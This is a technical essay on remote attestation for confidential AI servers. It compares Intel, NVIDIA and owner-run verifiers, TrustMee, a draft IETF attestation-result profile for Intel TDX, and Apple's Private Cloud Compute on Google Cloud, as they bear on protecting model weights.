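For TDX, the objection is weaker than it looks, because anyone who uses TDX already has to trust Intel. Intel says that one of its enclaves, which certifies the keys behind each quote, is the root of trust for every TDX machine. Intel could deceive an owner by certifying a false key, and the resulting quote would pass whether Azure or the owner ran the verifier. With a cloud's verifier, the owner has to trust the cloud too, so moving the check to Intel removes a party without adding one.

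Still, running an online verifier exposes Intel to attacks that certifying keys does not. Somebody who took over the service could issue passing tokens for computers with no protection. Intel's answer is an audit feature called Faithful Verification. For any token, a customer can request evidence that the programs that produced it ran in SGX enclaves whose measurements matched Intel's expected values at the time. This helps detect an intruder, but it can't protect a customer from Intel, which makes the enclaves and chooses the expected values. Microsoft's answer for Azure Attestation is much the same and has the same weakness.

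The objection has more force when Intel judges a competitor. Intel (2026) advertises in its annual platform security report that AMD reported 77 percent more vulnerabilities than Intel in confidential computing firmware from 2023 to 2025. The figure may be right, but Intel uses it to sell processors, so it is not a neutral judge of AMD's. There is no sign that Intel has ever skewed a result. However, its service covers Intel's CPUs in production but not AMD's, so an owner who relies on it exchanges dependence on a cloud for dependence on a CPU vendor.

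Intel also does not offer the service to customers in the People's Republic of China, so an owner with operations there would need a second verifier and a key service that accepts both.

### Verifiers that the owner runs

Trustee and Veraison are open-source verifiers that anyone can install. An owner who runs one chooses the policy, keeps the signing key for the results and doesn't need a chipmaker's permission to support a rival's processor. The owner also has to keep the software up to date and run it where the cloud provider can't alter it, which rules out an ordinary VM in the cloud it checks. NVIDIA's instructions for Trustee call for running it in a "trusted environment".

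Trustee, part of the Confidential Containers project, has a separate driver for each platform that reads the evidence and checks the signatures. A policy engine then compares the driver's output with the reference values, and Trustee signs the result. Veraison has a similar structure, with plugins instead of drivers. Sadri Sinaki and colleagues counted 11 drivers in Trustee, all running in the same process as the rest of the verifier. Veraison runs each plugin in its own process, which gives some protection if one has a bug. The two projects also duplicate work, such as the code for AMD SEV-SNP and for Arm's equivalent, CCA.

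The number of drivers depends on the clouds as well as the chips, because Azure's versions of TDX and SEV-SNP need their own drivers. An owner who moved from an AMD server in its own building to an Intel machine on Azure would need a new policy and new reference values, but would not have to write any verification code, because Trustee already has both drivers.

For GPUs, however, NVIDIA documents a setup in which Trustee sends the evidence to NRAS. The owner's verifier then checks the CPU and accepts NVIDIA's verdict on the GPU, as Intel's service does.

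There are reasons to expect this division of labour to last. Deshpande (2026), in *Challenges of Remote Attestation for Confidential Computing (CC) Workloads*, a talk by an Arm engineer that covers work on Veraison, argues that perhaps no single organisation will build a verifier for every component. It may lack the knowledge, or find the work too complex or expensive. Deshpande describes two ways to combine several verifiers:

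- A lead verifier sends each piece of evidence to a suitable specialist and merges the answers.
- Verifiers work in a chain, each adding a partial result before passing the evidence on.

Intel's arrangement with NVIDIA already resembles the lead-verifier model. A general version needs an agreed way for the verifiers to communicate, and as of February 2026 the IETF working group had not yet adopted the draft that proposes one. The key service must also be able to interpret the merged result. Deshpande notes that the current draft formats for attestation results need changes before they can express how the checked components relate.

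### TrustMee: evidence that names its own checker

Another approach, TrustMee (Sadri Sinaki et al., 2026), removes the platform-specific code from the verifier. The evidence includes a reference to a program that can check it, which the verifier obtains and runs. The program is in WebAssembly, a compact format originally designed to let web browsers run untrusted code in a sandbox, isolated from the rest of the computer.

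An attacker could send forged evidence along with a program that approves everything. To guard against this, TrustMee's verifier computes the program's hash and records it as a claim in the attestation result, together with the signer's public key if the program is signed. The owner's policy lists the hashes or signers that the owner accepts. The attacker's program would still run, but the result would fail the policy.

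For this to work, the program must have no influence over which policy applies. If the verifier chose its TDX policy whenever a program reported that it had checked TDX evidence, a malicious program could make that report. TrustMee requires the verifier to select the policy independently and to confirm that the policy permits this particular program.

A request can carry the program itself or just an identifier. The verifier looks first for a compiled copy in its cache, then for a copy in the request, and then in a public software registry. It doesn't need to trust the registry, because a substitute would have a different hash. Before running a program from an unknown signer, the verifier sets a fixed limit on its computation and blocks its network access, so the request has to include any certificates the program needs.

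Owners can approve programs by hash or by signer. Approving a hash fixes the exact version, so every bug fix requires a policy change. Approving a signer, such as a chipmaker, lets new versions through automatically. The signer then decides which versions are safe, and the verifier has to enforce expiry dates and revocations so nobody can run an old version with a known flaw.

#### What the team tested

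The team built TrustMee as a driver for Trustee and wrote programs for SEV-SNP, TDX and SGX, largely by adapting Trustee's own code. The same unmodified verifier handled all three.

They also wrote two programs for software that Trustee cannot check in this way. One reads the security policy of Kata Containers, a system that runs containers inside VMs. The policy controls what the untrusted host may request, including which container images it may start. Trustee reports only a hash of the policy, so an owner has to register a new hash whenever the list of images changes. The TrustMee program first verifies the TDX or SEV-SNP evidence and confirms that the policy belongs to that VM. It then lists the permitted images and commands as separate claims. A model owner could use these claims to write a rule about which software may run beside the weights.

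The other program uses the ReCFA scheme to check a recorded trace of a program's execution for illegal jumps. Nothing in this test tied the trace to a hardware TEE, although the team says a combined program could.

The hardware tests covered neither NVIDIA GPUs nor Azure's vTPM versions of TDX and SEV-SNP. The paper identifies both as among the main sources of complexity, and an owner of model weights on Azure would have to deal with both. The design should extend to them, since each needs only another program, but nobody has yet shown that it does for a full AI server.

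#### How fast it is

The team ran each test 50 times and measured the time from a request's arrival to the signed result, excluding network delays. For SEV-SNP, TrustMee took 3.67 times as long as Trustee's ordinary driver. Most of the difference came from running cryptographic code in WebAssembly. When the verifier did the cryptography outside the sandbox, the ratio fell to 1.47, a difference of under 3 milliseconds.

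TrustMee was 3.3 percent faster than Trustee's shipped driver for TDX and 6.7 percent faster for SGX. This comparison makes WebAssembly look faster than it is, because the team had also replaced Intel's verification library with a faster one. Against ordinary drivers that used the same new library, TrustMee was 3.17 times slower for TDX and 2.7 times slower for SGX.

The verifier also has to compile each program on first use, which took about half a second for SEV-SNP and a quarter of a second for TDX. These delays would matter little to an owner who checks a server once before sending it the key to a large model, but they could matter to a service that attests every new connection.

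#### What an owner still has to trust

If an approved program contains a mistake, it will produce wrong claims about its own platform, and TrustMee cannot detect them. The sandbox limits the damage to that platform, whereas a bug in one of Trustee's own drivers can also affect other platforms.

This design requires trusting the sandbox itself. TrustMee uses the WebAssembly runtime Wasmtime and its compiler, Cranelift. Cranelift's public records list two past bugs, from 2021 and 2023, that could have let a program escape the sandbox on this type of processor. The main security argument for the design is that the runtime stays the same size however many platforms the verifier supports.

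Somebody also has to decide whose programs to accept, and TrustMee does not define how. TrustMee expects the chipmaker to write and sign the program usually, though a trusted outside project could do so. An owner who accepts the chipmaker's program is again relying on the chipmaker to check its own product, but can see this in the result and choose a different program.

TrustMee would make one step of a move much easier, because an owner would accept a new platform by approving a program instead of upgrading the verifier. The owner would still need to know which measurements to expect from the new machine.

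### What every verifier needs from the manufacturer

Anyone can generate a key on a laptop and use it to sign a correctly formatted attestation report. A verifier can confirm that the signature matches the key, but the signature doesn't show where the key is held. For that, the verifier needs a certificate in which AMD, Intel or NVIDIA states that the key belongs to genuine hardware. Only the manufacturer can supply this endorsement, because only the manufacturer knows which secrets it put into its chips.

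Owners can sometimes produce their own reference values by rebuilding published firmware, as Scopelliti and colleagues did for AWS. NVIDIA does not publish its GPU firmware code, so owners have to accept NVIDIA's list of approved measurements.

NVIDIA provides three services for this. The Reference Integrity Manifest (RIM) service supplies the reference values, an OCSP service reports whether NVIDIA has revoked a certificate, and NRAS uses both to produce a verdict. NVIDIA runs NRAS in an attested enclave in the cloud. Customers can also do the checking themselves in two ways, which NVIDIA's *Integration Options* compares:

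| | Who checks the GPU | Network dependency, as NVIDIA rates it | What NVIDIA still supplies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote attestation | NVIDIA | High | The verdict, reference values and certificate status |
| Local attestation | Software on the GPU machine | Medium | Reference values and certificate status |
| Trust Outpost | The customer, on its own premises | Low | Reference values and certificate status, which the customer caches |

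In local attestation, the checking software runs on the machine it checks, so a remote key service can trust the result only if the CPU's evidence also covers that software. Trust Outpost avoids this problem and suits sites with no internet connection, but customers need an agreement with NVIDIA to get it, according to NVIDIA's *Customer-Managed Attestation*.

The dependence is contractual as well as technical. NVIDIA's (2025) terms for its free research tier cover all three services. They prohibit production use, offer no service-level agreement and bar customers from using the output to develop competing products without NVIDIA's written approval. Even an owner who runs Trustee and fetches only reference values would therefore need different terms from NVIDIA for production. NVIDIA also announced that all three services would require API keys from 15 August 2025, which would let it control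 access.

NVIDIA also collects IP addresses and each GPU's unique identity from these requests, and says it deletes them when it no longer needs them. This matters to an owner who wants to keep the location of its model weights private.

A common way to request these files would at least reduce the work of using hardware from several manufacturers. Deshpande notes that each vendor has its own interface and the data come in several formats. The IETF working group has adopted a proposal called CoSERV, which defines a single format for requesting and returning endorsements and reference values. Veraison's developers are building support for it. With CoSERV, an owner could keep one cache for AMD, Intel and NVIDIA, though each company would still have to vouch for its own products.

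Certificate status is the hardest of these to store, because it can change at any time. If NVIDIA revokes a GPU's certificate, NVIDIA's *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide* recommends that the customer stop using the device and get a replacement. A verifier with an old copy of the status would keep accepting that GPU. The owner can avoid this by requiring a fresh status check every time, but then an outage at NVIDIA can stop a healthy server from getting its key.

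## The case for one shared format for attestation results

An owner who runs models in several places may need several verifiers. Intel's service, for example, is not available in the People's Republic of China and does not check AMD machines in production. Each verifier issues its own kind of token, so the key service needs separate rules for each, and someone has to keep those rules equally strict.

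Six engineers at Microsoft, Intel and NVIDIA propose keeping different verifiers but having them all report results in the same format. *EAT Attestation Result (EAR) profile for Intel® Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)* (Kostal, Yeluri et al., 2026) defines that format for one kind of AI server. The engineers argue that the parties releasing secrets often have different business and regulatory requirements, which may force them to use more than one verifier. If every verifier used the same claims, a key service could apply one policy to all of them "without custom parsing or translation".

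The proposal deserves attention because the engineers' employers supply the cloud, the processor and the GPU in such a server, and each also runs a verifier. But it has no formal standing, because it is an Internet-Draft, a working document that anyone can submit to the IETF, and no working group has adopted it. Kostal and colleagues marked the latest version, dated 19 July 2026, as an independent submission, which can be published without the IETF's agreement. That version expires on 20 January 2027 unless they renew it. They mention no verifier that already issues these tokens.

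### How the scores work

The profile builds on two drafts from the IETF's working group on attestation. In the first, *Attestation Results for Secure Interactions*, Voit, Birkholz and colleagues (2026) define scores for eight aspects of a machine, such as its hardware, its configuration and the programs in its memory. Each score is a whole number that falls into one of four tiers:

| Tier | Standard values | What the verifier concludes |
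|---|---|---|
| None | −1, 0, 1 | Nothing, because of a fault or insufficient or unfamiliar evidence |
| Affirming | 2 to 31 | The machine passes on this aspect |
| Warning | 32 to 95 | There is a problem that may matter |
| Contraindicated | 96 to 127 | The machine is untrustworthy on this aspect |

A hardware score of 2 means the hardware is genuine and supported, and 32 means it is genuine but has known security vulnerabilities. A verifier must first consider whether a contraindicated score applies, then a warning score, then an affirming one.

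The second draft, *EAT Attestation Results* (Fossati, Voit and colleagues, 2026), defines a token, called an EAR, to hold the scores. Each component has its own part of the token, with a status that can't be better than that component's worst score. The token can also include an overall status, which can't be better than the worst component's status, so one warning anywhere stops the whole machine from being rated "affirming". The open-source verifier Veraison already produces results with an EAR software package, although its developers describe that package as alpha quality.

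### The sample token

Kostal and colleagues include a complete sample attestation result. It starts with the verifier's name, a nonce, an expiry time and two claims about the whole machine. The first claim, `ear_status`, gives the overall status as "affirming". The second, `ear_all_submods_bound`, is "true", which means that the verifier has proof that the parts belong together. The draft doesn't specify how verifiers should determine this.

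Below these claims are three parts:

| Part | Status | Scores | Details that need interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| `tdx`, the processor | Affirming | Identity 2, executables 2, hardware 2 | Firmware "OutOfDate", two Intel security advisories |
| `cvm_guest`, the virtual machine | Affirming | Identity 2, executables 2, configuration 2 | Secure Boot on, meets Azure's compliance baseline |
| `gpu_0`, the GPU | Affirming | Configuration 2, executables 2, hardware 2 | Two measured items with no reference value |

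The GPU part comes from NVIDIA's verifier and includes a purpose, "CC-Bounce-Buffer", which appears to be the mode in which the CPU and GPU exchange encrypted data through a shared buffer. The server's operator can also run checks on a GPU for its own maintenance, and the purpose prevents a key service from accepting the result of one of those checks by mistake.

The guest part contains a temporary public key for delivering secrets, which the verifier has extracted from the evidence. The key service uses this public key to encrypt the weights' key. This improves portability, because a key service that handles raw evidence has to trace the public key differently on each platform. With the shared format, the verifier does that work and the key service always finds the public key in the same place.

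The sample is an illustration, not output from a working system. Its issue date in October 2022 is the same as in an example by Fossati and colleagues, but the sample becomes valid in December 2025. The GPU's model field decodes to GH100, an NVIDIA Hopper chip, but the measurements are for a GB100, a Blackwell chip. All four of Intel's later boot registers contain values, although Suzaki found them all zero on Azure.

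### A policy for the key service

A key service could use the following policy with any verifier that issued these tokens:

```
Release the weights' key only if:
  the signature is from a verifier on the owner's list
  the current time is between "nbf" and "exp"
  eat_nonce is the nonce that the key service sent
  ear_status is "affirming"
  ear_all_submods_bound is "true"
  the parts are tdx, cvm_guest and the expected number of GPUs
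Then encrypt the weights' key to the key in "ephemeral-transfer-keys"
```

The policy contains no Intel firmware numbers or NVIDIA driver versions. If the owner switched to another verifier, only the list of accepted signers would change. The sample token would pass at any time in its eight-hour validity period if the signature, the nonce and the number of GPUs were correct.

The claim about binding is optional, so the key service has to treat a missing value as a failure. The claim is also an addition to the EAR format, and Fossati and colleagues require receivers to ignore any claim they don't recognise. A key service with only a general EAR reader would read "affirming" and ignore a statement that the GPU might be in another machine. The definition of the overall status doesn't require it to be lowered when the parts are not bound.

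The sample and the EAR format also use different names for the container that holds measurements from the machine. Kostal and colleagues call it `ear_evidence_claims`, while Fossati and colleagues call it `ear_attester_claims`. The mismatch should be easy to fix, since Fossati and colleagues thank four of the profile's six authors for comments, but for now even the shared syntax is unsettled.

### The same form with different judgements

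A cautious owner might add one more line to the policy:

```
  attester_tcb_status in the tdx part is "UpToDate"
```

The sample token now fails. Its TCB status, which describes the processor's firmware and other trusted components, is "OutOfDate", and the verifier lists advisories INTEL-SA-01192 and INTEL-SA-01245 as reasons. The verifier still rates the hardware 2 and marks the TDX part "affirming".

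This appears to conflict with the scoring rules. A machine with out-of-date firmware and two security advisories seems to fit a score of 32, which means genuine hardware with known vulnerabilities, and the verifier must check for that score before it checks for 2. A score of 32 would lower both the TDX part and the overall status to "warning", and even the short policy would then block the key's release.

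This may just be an oversight, since the sample is visibly assembled from different sources, but a verifier could also defend the score of 2. An advisory might concern a feature that this virtual machine doesn't use, or the verifier's policy might give operators a few months to install an update. Azure already raises its minimum for Intel machines more slowly than Intel does. Voit and colleagues leave it to verifiers to publish what kinds of evaluation they perform, and don't require proof of how a verifier reached a particular score. Two honest verifiers could therefore receive the same evidence, use the same format correctly by their own standards, and give a key service opposite answers.

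The GPU part has a similar problem. NVIDIA's verifier lists two items as missing from the reference values: the chip's fuses, which store permanent settings, and some of its boot firmware. No item contradicted a reference value, and the verifier scored the executables as 2, which should mean that the GPU has loaded only recognised and approved code. A stricter verifier might score them as 33, for unrecognised code, or 1, for evidence it cannot evaluate. NVIDIA may know that the two items are harmless, but the token contains no explanation.

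A missing score can also mislead. In one of Fossati and colleagues' examples, for Arm's version of a confidential VM, the verifier recognises the workload's identity but gives no score for its software. The workload's status is still "affirming", because a missing score doesn't lower it. Fossati and colleagues explain that the verifier may lack information about which software to expect, and that the relying party then has to complete the check. An owner who released weights based on the status alone would be sending them to software that nobody had checked.

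An owner's most important rule is usually about which disk image may hold the weights. The sample's guest part lists the vTPM registers that the verifier checked (0 to 7) but not their values, so the key service can't compare them with the owner's image. The owner has to put the expected values in the verifier's own policy, which the shared format identifies by name but does not standardise. A verifier can attach the raw evidence, but the key service would then have to parse Azure's format again. A single policy therefore covers only the rules that the key service checks. An owner who changes verifier still has to rewrite the rules in the verifier's policy and test that they are as strict as before.

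Kostal and colleagues could fairly answer that their format makes such disagreements visible. A key service can read the firmware status and overrule the verifier, using a rule like the extra line in the policy. But each such line makes the policy less portable, because an Intel status has no meaning on an AMD machine. Voit and colleagues wanted to avoid this by using few scores and having the verifier make the difficult decisions. They warn that without clear definitions, verifiers will attach large amounts of raw information that relying parties mostly can't interpret. The TDX part of the sample has three scores and 24 values copied from Intel's evidence.

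Verifiers would need more than a shared format to reach the same judgements. They would need, for instance, a published rule that any platform with an open advisory gets a 32 after 90 days, and the profile has no such rule. Until one exists, an owner should decide separately whether to trust each verifier on the list, and test each one with a machine that ought to fail.

### What changed between May and July

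The previous version of the draft, from May 2026, was more closely tied to Azure. Most of its claims about the guest had names that began with "azurevm". In July, Kostal and colleagues renamed these for the TPM, so `azurevm_kerneldebug_enabled` became `tpm_kerneldebug_enabled`. They also removed the claims for the version of Azure's attestation protocol and the hash of the Azure policy, and added one for whether the TPM is physical, virtual or firmware. In the new sample, a policy hash appears in the general list of policy identifiers, under a Microsoft label.

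Google Cloud and AWS also supply vTPMs, so a verifier for either could now use many of these names without implying that its machines run on Azure. But several definitions still refer to "the Azure VM", and one claim indicates whether the machine started with Microsoft's default Secure Boot keys. AWS customers have to supply their own keys, so a policy that required this claim to be true could reject a sound machine there.

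The most obviously Azure-specific claim, `x_ms_compliance_status`, remains. Its value in the sample is "azure-compliant-cvm-guestvm". Microsoft defines the baseline behind this claim, and no other cloud can meet it. An owner who wants to be able to leave Azure should keep the claim out of the key service's policy.

Renaming claims can also break rules that early adopters have already written. Suppose somebody had written a rule in May to refuse any machine where `azurevm_kerneldebug_enabled` was true. A July token has no such claim, so the rule would no longer refuse a machine with kernel debugging enabled. It is safer to require that the claim is present and false. A version identifier in the token would help the key service detect the change, but the sample has only a placeholder for it.

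### What the profile leaves out

Kostal and colleagues limit the profile to confidential VMs with Intel TDX and NVIDIA GPUs on Azure. This excludes every AMD host, including the Azure machines that combine AMD processors with H100s.

They also assume that the set of GPUs never changes after the machine starts. The token describes the machine only as it was when it produced the evidence, so the operator must block any attempt to add a GPU later, and any change requires a full new attestation. If one GPU in a server of eight fails, the key service should refuse the whole server, because the profile cannot express that the other seven are acceptable. That is a sensible default for protecting weights, but it means one faulty GPU also takes the seven working ones out of use.

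Kostal and colleagues also assume, more restrictively, that each GPU keeps any secrets it receives to itself and does not share confidential data over direct connections such as NVLink. A model that fits on one GPU can satisfy this, even if a server runs eight copies. The largest models are too big for one GPU, so they are split across several, which constantly exchange intermediate results, normally over NVLink. The profile as written does not cover that arrangement, so owners of frontier models, who have the most valuable weights to protect, are the least likely to be able to use it. The token also has no claim that records whether the links are off, so the key service would have to get that information another way.

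As of December 2026, AMD processors, Google's TPUs and AWS appear to have no comparable profile for attestation results, and creating one would take different work for each.

An AMD profile could keep the guest and GPU parts almost unchanged and replace the TDX part. It would have to define claims for the launch digest, the firmware versions and the type of signing key, and allow for reports that do not identify the individual processor. It would also need an equivalent of Intel's "OutOfDate" status. AMD's report contains version numbers, so the profile would have to specify who decides which versions are too old.

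The profile for TPUs, Google's own AI chips, would have to begin with the evidence: what the chip signs, who publishes the approved firmware values, and how a TPU proves that it belongs to a particular confidential VM. Google designs the chips and runs the cloud, so the profile should also state which claims depend solely on trusting Google.

AWS's key service checks NitroTPM's measurements itself, so a profile would be useful only to owners who check them elsewhere. The profile would also have to define what score to give the hardware when neither AMD nor Intel has signed the evidence.

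The nearest thing to an AMD counterpart is *CoRIM profile for AMD SEV-SNP ATTESTATION_REPORT* (Glaze, 2025), which covers an earlier step. It sets out a common format for the reference values and keys that a verifier needs to check AMD's reports. Glaze works at Google, which suggests some interest in AMD support outside AMD. The format would help people build verifiers, but it would never reach a key service.

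*An EAT Profile for Composite Platform Attestation* (Sun, Krishnamurthy and Golizadeh Mojarad, 2026), a newer proposal from Microsoft and NVIDIA, also concerns what goes into the verifier. It describes a signed bundle of evidence from all the devices in a server, with each device's evidence kept in its original format. The bundle does not depend on one CPU maker, and it can include evidence from network cards as well as GPUs. However, the proposal is meant for the server's operator and explicitly leaves attestation by tenants out of scope, so a company renting the server to run its model would still need something like the profile by Kostal and colleagues.

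### Whether a narrow start is a problem

Supporters can reply that this is how wider standards begin. The three companies know their own products well enough to define every claim, and waiting for AMD, AWS and Google to agree might have produced nothing. The draft's history partly supports this argument. *EAT profile for Intel® Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) attestation result* (Kostal, Dittakavi and colleagues, 2023) covered only the processor, and its authors came only from Microsoft and Intel. They were still revising it in December 2024. By May 2026 the group had brought in NVIDIA and was describing the guest and the GPUs too. The July draft invites other verifier providers to adopt and extend the work.

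So far, though, the work has expanded to cover more parts of the same kind of server, but not a second CPU maker. In one respect its scope has narrowed, since the abstract of the 2023 profile did not mention Azure. AMD, AWS and Google have no authors on the draft, so they have less reason to adopt names and baselines that competitors chose.

If an AMD profile did appear, an owner who moved to an AMD server could keep the short policy's checks on the nonce, overall status, binding and delivery key. The owner would have to remove the line about Intel's firmware, and somebody would have to decide what rule for AMD would be equally strict.

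## The case for building one design over several vendors: Apple's Private Cloud Compute on Google Cloud

An organisation with enough engineers can define the security it wants and build it on one vendor's hardware, then on another's, without waiting for chipmakers and clouds to agree on a common evidence format. The vendors' evidence still differs, but the organisation's own software handles the differences, so its users deal with one set of rules.

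Apple has built one design over several vendors with Private Cloud Compute (PCC), the service that answers Apple Intelligence requests too large for an iPhone or a Mac. PCC started in 2024 on Apple's own chips in Apple's own data centres. In June 2026 Apple extended it to Google Cloud, where it runs on Intel processors and NVIDIA GPUs in machines with a Google security chip. The central step in PCC is that a device withholds the key to its data until a server has proved what it is running. Apple designed PCC to protect users' requests, not model weights, but a model owner needs the same step.

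### Five requirements that name no chip

In Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, the post that introduced the service, the company argued that the usual security model for cloud services was not a viable starting point. PCC has five requirements instead:

- **Stateless computation:** a server uses a request only to answer it, and keeps nothing afterwards.
- **Enforceable guarantees:** hardware and cryptography enforce the promises, so they don't rest on company policy.
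- **No privileged runtime access:** no administrator can look at users' data while the server is running.
- **Non-targetability:** nobody can single out one person's requests, for example by steering them to a compromised server.
- **Verifiable transparency:** outsiders can inspect the software and confirm that the servers run it.

The user's device enforces much of this. According to *The Provenance–Privacy Paradox* (Husain and Nguyen, 2026), the device validates the server's attestation before it hands over the key that decrypts a request. It also confirms that the measured software appears in a transparency log, a public record that Apple can add to but can't alter without detection. The request travels through a relay run by another company, which hides the user's internet address from Apple.

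None of the five requirements depends on a particular processor, which is why Apple could keep them all when it moved to Google's machines.

### What Apple and Google had to build

Apple says in *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* that it built its new models with technology behind Google's Gemini family, and that it wanted NVIDIA GPUs in Google Cloud for the most demanding tasks, such as complex reasoning and tool use. It did not present the expansion as a way to escape a supplier. Jonathan Sandhu, a systems architect quoted in InfoQ's *Apple Extends Private Cloud Compute to Google Cloud for the First Time*, more bluntly described the design as an engineering solution to "a business dependency problem".

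The new servers combine three vendors' protections. *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* (Patil and Lagar-Cavilla, 2026) explains that Intel TDX isolates the virtual machine, NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs protect the data during inference, and Google's Titan chip checks the host machine and how it boots.

A customer could rent most of these parts, but Apple did not accept the usual argument for a confidential VM, which is that the tenant can then ignore the host. Software outside the VM can sometimes infer secrets from side channels, such as timing or the use of shared hardware. Apple therefore includes everything from the firmware through the host and guest operating systems to the application in its trusted computing base (TCB). This makes the TCB much larger than usual, so Apple needed a host that outsiders could inspect, and it built an open-source host stack with Google. In a conference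 talk reported in Converge Digest's *Apple Extends Private Cloud Compute Beyond Apple Data Centers* (2026), Apple's head of security engineering, Ivan Krstić, said that attestation covers both the guest and the host. CENSUS, by contrast, had to trust Google's closed firmware when it tested a similar machine as an ordinary customer.

Apple also keeps an append-only ledger of all the Google Cloud hardware in the PCC fleet, to reduce the risk of supply-chain attacks. Attestation normally proves that a chip is genuine, but a genuine chip could be in an attacker's laboratory. If a server must also be in Apple's ledger, the attacker has to get that machine added to the ledger or compromise one already there.

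Inside the virtual machines, Apple reused patterns from its own servers. A separate process reads the incoming network data for each request, so a malicious request reaches that process first. The shared inference software restarts after a short time. The attested keys are kept in another confidential VM, which takes no external input.

Apple also decides which software may run. Its devices trust only software that Apple has cryptographically approved, so if Google changed a program on its own machines, users' devices should refuse to send anything to those machines.

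### Two independent roots of trust

Every chain of signatures in an attestation starts from a root of trust, a component that the verifier has to accept without further proof. Most of the deployments described so far have one root for each component: Intel or AMD vouches for the processor, and NVIDIA for the GPU. For components that an attacker could use to extract user data, Apple requires at least two, from independent vendors. In outline, the check becomes:

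```
Accept the component only if:
  vendor A's chain of signatures is valid
  vendor B's chain of signatures is valid
  both show software that Apple has approved
```

This protects against failures like the one in the first SEV-SNP chips, when researchers became able to forge AMD's reports. If an attacker did the same to one of Apple's suppliers, the forged report would satisfy only one of the chains. The attacker would still need to break the other vendor's root or persuade that vendor to help. The benefit is largest when the two roots share no code, keys or staff, because a mistake in anything they share could defeat both.

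Some accounts claim more than Apple does. InfoQ writes that compromising Intel, NVIDIA or Google alone is not enough to break the verification, and *Private Cloud Compute and the Trust Infrastructure Behind Apple’s OS 27* (Wondrasek, 2026) makes a similar claim. Apple limits the measure to software attestation, and to components that could leak user data if compromised. Apple does not say in its announcement which two vendors vouch for which component.

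The difference matters most for the GPU, which has to work on decrypted data. If a flaw in an NVIDIA chip let an attacker read its memory, correct signatures from Intel and Google would not stop the leak. A second signature also would not expose a bug in software that Apple had approved, because both vendors would correctly report that the approved software was running. Two roots of trust don't by themselves prove that the CPU and GPU are in the same machine, so the design needs a separate defence against relay attacks, in which an attacker passes off a GPU elsewhere as the local one.

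### What moved and what did not

| Part of the design | On Apple silicon | On Google Cloud |
|---|---|---|
| Security requirements | Five | The same five |
| Who approves the software | Apple | Apple |
| What outsiders can inspect | Published binaries and a research version of the server | Published binaries, with research tools and access to live servers promised |
| Evidence | Apple's attestation format | Evidence rooted in several vendors' hardware |
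| Boot chain | Apple's secure boot | A new chain that includes Google's Titan |
| GPU and driver | Apple's | NVIDIA's |
| Host | Apple's own servers | Open-source host stack made with Google |

The upper half of the table is mostly policy, which carried over, while the lower half is engineering that Apple and its partners had to redo. The original design was closely tied to Apple's chips. For example, the contents list of Apple's security guide, which ConductAtlas reproduces, includes appendices on the format of Apple's boot manifest and on constructing a software release from an Apple boot ticket. An Intel server has no such ticket, so even the entries in the transparency log presumably need a new definition of a release.

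A phone still sends data only to servers running software that Apple has approved. But before the phone's check can apply that rule, something has to interpret evidence from Intel, NVIDIA and Google, a step that wasn't needed on Apple's own servers. A model owner who copied the approach would have to interpret the same kind of evidence in the key service, or in a verifier in front of it.

### What outside researchers have found

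Most of the independent evidence concerns PCC on Apple silicon. In *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute*, Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues (2026) reverse-engineered the software on Apple's devices and tested the service between December 2025 and early March 2026. The devices used the PCC protocol, but the service checked access tokens less strictly than Apple's documents and source code imply. A token meant for one request worked two to five times. Tokens taken from a different Mac also worked, although Apple's documentation says that the service checks whether a user's two kinds of token belong together. The servers also accepted a token whose signature the researchers had overwritten with zeros, even though the published source code contains a check for this.

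These faults affect who can use the service but don't reveal what anyone asked. They matter here because the published code didn't reliably show what the servers did. Apple doesn't offer reproducible builds, so outsiders can't confirm that the source matches the program in the log. They can study the published program, but Apple has removed the names that would make it easier to read.

In July 2026 a researcher at the security firm Sentry described a flaw in the software that sets up a PCC server. Apple had paid $150,000 for the finding. According to Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026), the flaw undermined PCC's privacy guarantees. The researcher found it using the test environment Apple provides, which supports the case for Apple's openness. Wondrasek reports that Apple has fixed the flaw, and that attestation had covered the installed software but not some editable configuration files.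 A second root of trust would not have helped if it signed the same incomplete measurement. Nobody has shown that the flaw affected the servers on Google Cloud.

Husain and Nguyen raise a more basic objection: attestation identifies a program but doesn't show how it behaves. They built a small imitation of PCC on ordinary computers, with two programs that process photographs. One returned the processed picture. The other returned the same picture but also kept a gradient, the adjustments a model would make to learn from it. In tests on 27 photographs, both programs passed the same attestation and log checks and returned identical files. From the gradient, which was about 48 kilobytes, Husain and Nguyen could almost perfectly reconstruct the 64-by-64-pixel image used to compute it.

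The test doesn't show that Apple learns from users' photographs, and they don't claim that it does. They also assume that the authority in charge has approved the dishonest program. On PCC, Apple would have to approve such a program and publish it, where somebody might notice. The missing builds and names that Dittmar and colleagues complain about make that less likely, because they make the published programs harder to read. Husain and Nguyen also point out that the move to Google Cloud adds independent roots but gives users more vendors, firmware and supply chains to trust.

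### How far the rollout has gone

In June, Apple said PCC on Google Cloud would be "gradually ramping towards the complete set of protections" during a summer preview. Some protections were therefore missing at the start, and the announcement doesn't list them. According to Wondrasek, Apple's new operating systems were already sending larger requests to Google Cloud by late August. Apple also continues to run its own servers.

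Apple promised an updated security guide and details of the research programme for later in 2026. It also commissions independent audits of how it provisions PCC servers, according to its certification pages, but the latest report that Wondrasek mentions covers April 2026, before the expansion. InfoQ notes that the financial terms and the Google Cloud regions are undisclosed. The region may matter little for users' requests if the servers keep nothing, but a model owner allowed to hold weights only in certain countries would need to know it.

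### What another organisation could copy

Apple now has a second hardware base, which few users of confidential computing have. But its accounts describe new workloads on Google Cloud, not the same model running on both bases. Wondrasek says that Apple's most capable server model was optimised for NVIDIA GPUs. If Google Cloud became unavailable, Apple might be able to move that model to its own chips, or it might have to use a weaker model. The expansion is good evidence that different vendors can meet the same security requirements, but much weaker evidence that a workload can be moved between them.

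The new base also depends on Intel, NVIDIA and Google all at once. Requiring two signatures makes forgery harder, but it also lets either signer stop the service through an outage, a revoked certificate or a firmware update that changes a measurement. Titan is Google's own chip, so moving from Google Cloud to Azure or AWS would require another root of trust and another cloud provider willing to open its host software.

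That willingness is hard to obtain. Google helped engineer a host stack specifically for PCC, and Apple brought it one of the largest consumer AI services in the world. Google would probably refer a hospital or small AI company that asked for the same to its standard documentation. Patil and Lagar-Cavilla write that the advances "will benefit all Google Cloud customers", but they announce no product that gives other customers the open host. If Google did offer one, smaller organisations could get much of Apple's result without its bargaining power.

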